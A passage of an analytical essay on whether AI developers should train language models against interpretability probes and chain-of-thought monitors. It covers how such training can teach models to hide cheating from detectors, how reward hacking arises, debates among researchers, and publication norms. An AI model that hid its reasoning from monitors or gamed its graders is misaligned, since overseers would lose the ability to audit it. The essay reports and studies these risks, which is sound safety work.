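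Some training on the chain of thought may be harmless. The April post cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who split the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. They predicted that the chain of thought would become less informative only when the two parts conflict, and their experiments supported this. For the coding model, a penalty on thoughts about cheating conflicts with a grader that rewards cheating, but rewarding the model for writing its reasoning clearly probably creates no conflict.

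The same test could help with probes. A probe for cheating conflicts with the rest of the reward when the grader is flawed, while a probe for false claims conflicts much less, since Gemma could satisfy it by answering that it doesn't know. This lower conflict resembles the condition behind "not fighting backprop", and differences in the degree of conflict may partly explain why experiments on probes have reached such different results. They could also affect how far the findings of Baker and colleagues generalise. Their monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, and the April post cites Josh Levy's argument that a monitor with access to both might have made honest work the easier option.

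A developer can decide to leave a signal out of training and still train on it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers can accidentally put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out in many ways, and that this can make their evaluations badly misleading. OpenAI had a similar problem when some of its graders saw the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It reported that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that these results are moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because they rule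 out a very large and easily measured effect.

A developer that keeps some probes for testing would also need to keep them from influencing training indirectly, which could happen if someone used their scores to filter data, choose between checkpoints or tune a grader. Recording every such use would at least let auditors know which probes they could still treat as independent.

### Whether the check is worth protecting

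The objection assumes that interpretability audits are worth preserving. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that this wasn't settled. He knew of no lie detector he trusted. Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He considered those uses experimental and didn't think the cards' conclusions depended on them. He granted only one important use of model internals, in probes that detect misuse.

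Misuse probes are also the easiest to protect. Developers have labelled examples of harmful requests, so they can refit the probe for each new model and measure how much it misses. Audits for hidden goals are harder to protect because they have no such labels, but by Nanda's account there was also less working technology to lose at the start of 2026. That judgement could go out of date quickly.

A weak check may still be worth keeping if the alternatives get worse. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, lists several reasons to expect chains of thought to become less informative. Developers may penalise long reasoning, accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, build larger models that rely on it less, or adopt designs that don't use it at all. The paper says a measured decline would be a signal to rely on chains of thought less. Auditors would then have to rely more on the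 model's internals, and Schoen's point about having nowhere further back to look would matter more.

Obfuscation affects a particular trained model and doesn't ruin the tool for others. A developer that saves a checkpoint before using internals in training can return to it if the audit gets worse. Returning is much harder once the method is a standard part of training, with later stages built on it and no recent model trained without it for comparison.

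Developers can also test an audit before relying on it. For future work, the Aether researchers are considering a simpler measure, how often a held-out detector would fail to catch a model known to cheat (q in the formula above). To estimate it, a developer could train several small models with a deliberate flaw, with and without the method, and see which ones the auditors catch. The estimate would be rough, because even if the auditors caught all of 20 flawed models, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Developers would also learn little about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

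## Deciding whether the research should be done and published

Studying a training method is much less dangerous than using it on a frontier model. If a researcher trains a small open model against a probe until no probe can read it, the experiment produces one unusable model and a useful finding. The harm would come later, if a developer applied the same method to a model that people rely on.

One can therefore oppose using these methods and still support the research. Byrnes comes close to this position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He opposes the straightforward versions for language models but wants people to study whether some version could help align more advanced AI. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI suggests that if lie detectors stayed accurate under the pressure of training, developers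 could use them to make models honest as well as to monitor them, though it adds that the research "is not there yet".

### The case against the research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda guesses that people object to the research itself because they think the methods are likely enough to harm safety if developers use them, and the research is likely enough to make developers use them. The objection needs both claims, because a harmful method does no damage if nobody adopts it, and the research isn't to blame if developers would have adopted the method anyway.

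The objection also leaves something out, which is easier to see in symbols. Let p₀ be the chance that a frontier developer uses these methods if no more research appears, and h₀ the expected harm if it does. Let p₁ and h₁ be the same quantities if the research goes ahead. Then

change in expected harm = p₁h₁ − p₀h₀

Critics mostly worry that research makes developers more likely to use these methods. Nanda's defence depends on research also making that use less harmful, because it can show which versions of a method ruin an audit and which don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research doubles the chance of use from 10% to 20%. If it also cuts the harm from use from 10 units to 4, expected harm falls from 1 unit to 0.8. If it cuts the harm only to 6, expected harm rises to 1.2. Research that doubles the chance of use therefore has to halve the harm to break even. If the methods turn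 out to improve safety, wider use is beneficial.

Nobody has credible estimates of any of these quantities. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on harm, and Nanda says he doesn't know whether using the methods in frontier training would do more good than harm. Some critics are also unsure. The LessWrong discussion in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* acknowledges that choosing between parts of a gradient looks structurally different from penalising a model's bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference matters.

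### Whether laboratories would find the methods anyway

Nanda thinks a frontier laboratory could work most of this out for itself. He thinks outsiders can't do the hard parts, which are getting a method to run on the laboratory's own infrastructure and finding the exact recipe for its own model. He doubts that a laboratory would pay an outside company much more than the cost of rediscovering the work, which he expects to be at most about $25 million and probably much lower.

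If he is right, holding back public research would barely slow a laboratory that had already decided to use these methods. Much of the work is public anyway, so one more paper on technique adds little. Prasad and colleagues published their probe rewards in detail, and Nanda notes that he, FAR.AI and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have all worked in the area.

Laboratories have far more ideas than engineers to try them, and they often don't know which ideas deserve the effort. A paper showing that a method works very well, such as a probe reward that clearly beats every alternative, could persuade a laboratory to start work that it was always able to do. Research can also bring adoption forward. This matters even if laboratories would have used these methods by 2030 regardless, because they might start before auditors have tools that still work on the resulting models.

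### Relying on the methods being hard to use

Nanda is not worried about the near future, mainly because these methods are hard to fit into a frontier training stack. He thinks laboratories are likely to do that work only if it offers major gains and there is serious political will. But he also wants the research done because the methods might be very helpful. If they are, there would be major gains, which would probably help create the political will.

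The engineering difficulty mostly blocks methods that few developers would have wanted anyway, because they offer little benefit. It offers little protection against a method that has large, visible benefits but also makes audits less reliable. Engineers would see the benefits in their test scores within days, but the damage might not show up until an auditor missed something. The difficulty is also much smaller for a probe reward than for the other methods.

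In his essay, McGrath argues that intentional design, Goodfire's name for steering what a model learns from each example, would help with more than alignment. He expects it to let models learn from far fewer examples by using written feedback, with a "dramatically better return to scale". A reward is a single number, whereas an expert can write a paragraph explaining what was wrong and where, and he thinks interpretability could direct that information to the relevant parts of the network. If he is right, laboratories will want to use intentional design to improve capability, regardless of its effect on audits.

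If a laboratory needed a year to build one of these methods into its training, other researchers could use that year to find out how it affects detectors. The delay only helps if somebody does this, so the engineering difficulty is a reason to test the methods now.

### Who has to prove what

Schoen, who defended the held-out detector in the comments on Nanda's post, also thinks laboratories will adopt any method that is useful for capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He calls this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof", since the developer ought to show that a method is safe.

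Schoen's examples come from chain of thought. He says that Anthropic at first trained against it, and that OpenAI had to write a paper to argue that this causes obfuscation. He adds that OpenAI still puts some pressure on the chain of thought through deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, and hasn't shown that this avoids the problem. He expects the same to happen with model internals. He predicts that someone will offer a method that seems to solve reward hacking by training against a detector, and that the laboratory will use it even though nobody has a second detector they are sure still works after the training.

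Nanda replied that testing for obfuscation is easy, so someone else could do it even if Goodfire cared only about capabilities and never checked. He said he would probably give the project to a scholar at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He considers it a high priority to find out how dangerous these methods are.

He also conceded that evidence of obfuscation wouldn't be enough to stop a laboratory from using a method. The evidence would have to show either that the method had passed the tests without doing its job, or that the interpretability tool it broke was important. That argument was easier to make for chain of thought, because anyone can read the text and it is plainly useful. By his account, only probes for misuse clearly meet that standard so far. This makes Schoen's worry worse, because a laboratory could accept that a method breaks lie detectors and still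 use it on the grounds that nobody trusted them anyway.

The test itself is also harder than "easy" suggests. A new researcher can show that one method makes one probe unreliable in a small model, but showing that a method leaves other detectors intact is much harder, as the Aether results suggest. Outsiders can only test methods they know about. Goodfire's essay doesn't give an algorithm for its pirate-speech example, so nobody else can check how such an algorithm affects an audit.

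Nanda also replies that a taboo would rest on untested assumptions. He points out that a model's final answer and its chain of thought both look like ordinary output at first glance, and that researchers had to find out that training on the answer was acceptable but training on the chain of thought wasn't. He thinks methods of training on internals may also differ, with some harmless and others ruinous.

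This is a good argument against banning the research, but a laboratory that wants to use the result still bears the burden of proof. Schoen's argument also gives people who fear these methods a reason to want more experiments, because if laboratories adopt any method that hasn't been shown to cause harm, someone has to test for harm.

### Goodfire's incentives

On 5 February 2026, the same day as McGrath's essay, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It said the company was beginning to put more energy into training, and invited partners "building high-stakes or frontier systems". The other half of the business is scientific discovery, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on biological data.

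Critics asked how a company like Goodfire would earn back its investors' money. One commenter on Nanda's post said the real objection was that Goodfire planned to help frontier companies train on internals for money. The commenter couldn't see where else more than $1.2 billion in future profits would come from, but was confused that so many people called this a bad business plan. Nanda thought it was a bad plan because there were only about five possible customers, and each could redo the work cheaply. He would instead have sold to companies that fine-tune open models, because those companies are less sophisticated and far more numerous. He also thought that scientific discoveries might pay well, and that some investors might be making a speculative bet on an exciting field.

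McGrath gave similar reasons in a LessWrong discussion, arguing that any laboratory that bought a training method would want exclusive use of it. Goodfire could therefore in effect sell to only one laboratory, and would have to charge an enormous price. The laboratory would be better off building the method itself at that price, and it would learn how, because Goodfire could hardly help with the integration without revealing the method. The critic questioning him replied that a laboratory could avoid these problems by buying Goodfire. Anthropic has already invested in the company. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* (2025) lists Anthropic among the participants in an earlier funding round, and says that Goodfire was collaborating with leading model developers.

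McGrath himself asked why Goodfire didn't promise never to take leading laboratories as customers. He answered that it might want to sell them monitoring tools and limited techniques, and that a good alignment technique is worthless unless developers use it "when it counts". If Goodfire found a technique that met its standards, the promise would keep that technique out of the models where it mattered most. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how it would reach those models.

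That reason is coherent, but it leaves a lot to McGrath's judgement. He would require a strong solution to the train/test issue before a frontier run, and he didn't say what would count as strong or who outside the company would decide. A forum comment also wouldn't bind a future owner. Goodfire described itself in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit but doesn't oblige them to turn customers away. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* commits the company to regular safety audits and openness about its safety measures, among other things, but these commitments are too general to determine who may buy a training method.

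McGrath did make one firmer commitment, not to work on self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that makes itself far more capable than people. The critic welcomed this but pointed out that the leading laboratories say they intend to build such AI within a few years, so the commitment seemed to rule out working for them. The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements, some of them secret, not to criticise the company. McGrath called the concern fair and said the default paperwork no longer included such terms. Whether employees feel free to speak up matters because they would probably be among the first to notice if a method were damaging audits.

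Yet the same critic strongly favoured measuring how large the effects on audits are, and doubted only that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, given its commercial plans. So McGrath, Nanda and one of Goodfire's most persistent critics agree that someone should run these experiments.

Goodfire doesn't appear to have announced a sale of training methods to a frontier laboratory since then. In March 2026 Balsam and McGrath went on the Cognitive Revolution podcast to discuss how to combine alignment research with a public-benefit business. In June the company published work on detecting when a model suspects it is being tested, and on predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training starts. In July it launched Silico in private beta, which offers probe rewards to outside customers. This looks more like the market Nanda described than the one the critics feared, though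 it is hard to tell from a private beta who the customers will be in two years.

Whatever Goodfire promises about sales, people at frontier laboratories will read what it publishes, and their laboratories can benefit without being customers. After Cammarata published his essay on readable neurons in October, an observer quoted in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) found OpenAI staff from outside interpretability ecstatic, while interpretability researchers called the work "fine".

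### The 2023 debate about publishing

Interpretability researchers had argued about this three years earlier, when the worry was that explaining how networks work would help people build more capable ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) gave arguments for both sides. Publishing lets more people build on a result and find its mistakes, and it brings newcomers into the field. But most readers of machine learning papers care more about capability than alignment, and publication can't be undone. The post also predicted that a few findings would account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a run of harmless papers wouldn't show that the next one was safe.

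The best-known example was H3, a language model architecture from December 2022. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. H3 replaced most of these comparisons with a method whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Its designers used a simple recall task inspired by Anthropic's study of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers also credited Anthropic's research.

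*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) concluded from this that the risk was real, although its author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer. One of the people behind the earlier post replied that the example shouldn't change anyone's mind much. As far as he knew, no capability advance inspired by interpretability had yet lasted in the best models, but he called this weak reassurance, since a single exception could matter a great deal.

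Two commenters in these discussions agreed that far more people work on capability than on interpretability or alignment, but drew opposite conclusions. One argued that publishing must help the smaller field more, because each paper adds proportionally more to it. The other argued that any useful result would go mostly to capability, because more people would use it and their problem is easier. Who is right depends on how directly capability researchers can use the paper. The induction heads study explained a mechanism, from which someone else had to invent an architecture, whereas a paper on probe rewards already contains a training method. Interpretability's good record up to 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of publishing research on training on internals.

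Nanda drew this distinction in his contribution to the 2023 post. He thought most worries about indirect effects were too hard to track and likely to paralyse people, but he singled out using interpretability to assist reinforcement learning from human feedback. He wrote that this could easily improve both capability and alignment, and that it was important to test whether it worked or "just breaks the interpretability techniques". His position in 2026 is much the same.

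Others wanted stricter rules. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted, ideally, a large community that would share its research freely among its members, keep it from the rest of the world, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He said this would take magic powers of coordination. Stephen Casper argued that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing, and that people who do risky work should have no stake in the profits. Goodfire's staff would not qualify, and neither would most researchers at frontier laboratories, presumably including Nanda. Taken literally, the rule would leave risky work to universities and non-profit groups, which can't easily test anything at frontier scale.

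### Choices for a researcher

No choice of target behaviour minimises both the risk of damaging audits and the risk of advancing capabilities. If Nanda's guess is right, training for tidier code damages audits much less than training for honesty, but tidier code is also something a laboratory would pay for. A commenter on the H3 case study recommended the opposite, work aimed narrowly at a model's values, because capability researchers would have little use for it. Researchers who mainly want to know how badly audits can fail have to study deception and reward hacking, and can do so on models that nobody will deploy. If the goal is a method that developers could safely use soon, it would be better to start with a habit such as inventing citations, where honest answers are easy to learn and outsiders can check the facts.

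Small open models are the sensible place to begin. Researchers can do many training runs on them, and by Nanda's account this work leaves out the two things a laboratory would find hardest, which are the infrastructure and the recipe for its own model. Testing three or four sizes is worth the extra computing, because a trend across sizes in how quickly detectors fail is better evidence about a frontier model than one careful result at a single size. Staff at a frontier laboratory can also train a copy of a real model, without ever releasing the copy, to answer questions that nobody else can.

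Researchers should plan tests for obfuscation from the start. Nanda says he doesn't know whether a new probe would still work after training against a frozen one, whether training against a probe also breaks activation oracles, or how much harder a probe is to fool when no gradient passes through it. A team that reports a drop in bad behaviour can usually answer at least one of these questions with a little more work, provided that it saves its checkpoints and runs a control without the detector. A paper that reports the benefit without testing for obfuscation leaves laboratories in the position Schoen describes, with a useful method and no evidence of harm.

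The 2023 post recommended deciding case by case how widely to share a result. The options range from a private document for a few trusted readers, to a post on a specialist forum, to a public preprint or conference paper. A project on training with model internals usually produces several outputs, some of which should be shared more widely than others. The defaults below are one way to apply the post's advice.

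| What the project produced | Main risk of releasing it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a method damages detectors | Someone could use it to evade audits deliberately | Publish in full, since laboratories may act on nothing less |
| Code for testing whether detectors still work | Very little | Publish |
| A method with modest benefits in small models | Somewhat faster adoption | Publish together with the obfuscation tests |
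| A recipe with large gains in large models | Adoption before anyone has checked the effect on audits | Share with a few outside testers first |
| The specific probes and examples reserved for audits | Developers train on them, by choice or by accident | Publish how they work and keep the particular set private |

The last row addresses a risk that the 2023 post called leaking the test set. If every good test for deception is public, developers can train their models until they pass, so the post advised keeping some tests secret. But outsiders can't find mistakes in secret tests. Publishing a test's design while withholding its examples gives up some secrecy so that outsiders can criticize the design.

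Sharing an effective training method with testers first also delays everyone else who might find a flaw in it. A fixed publication date would limit the delay. The testers could then report how the method affects detectors in the same week that laboratories learn about its performance benefits.
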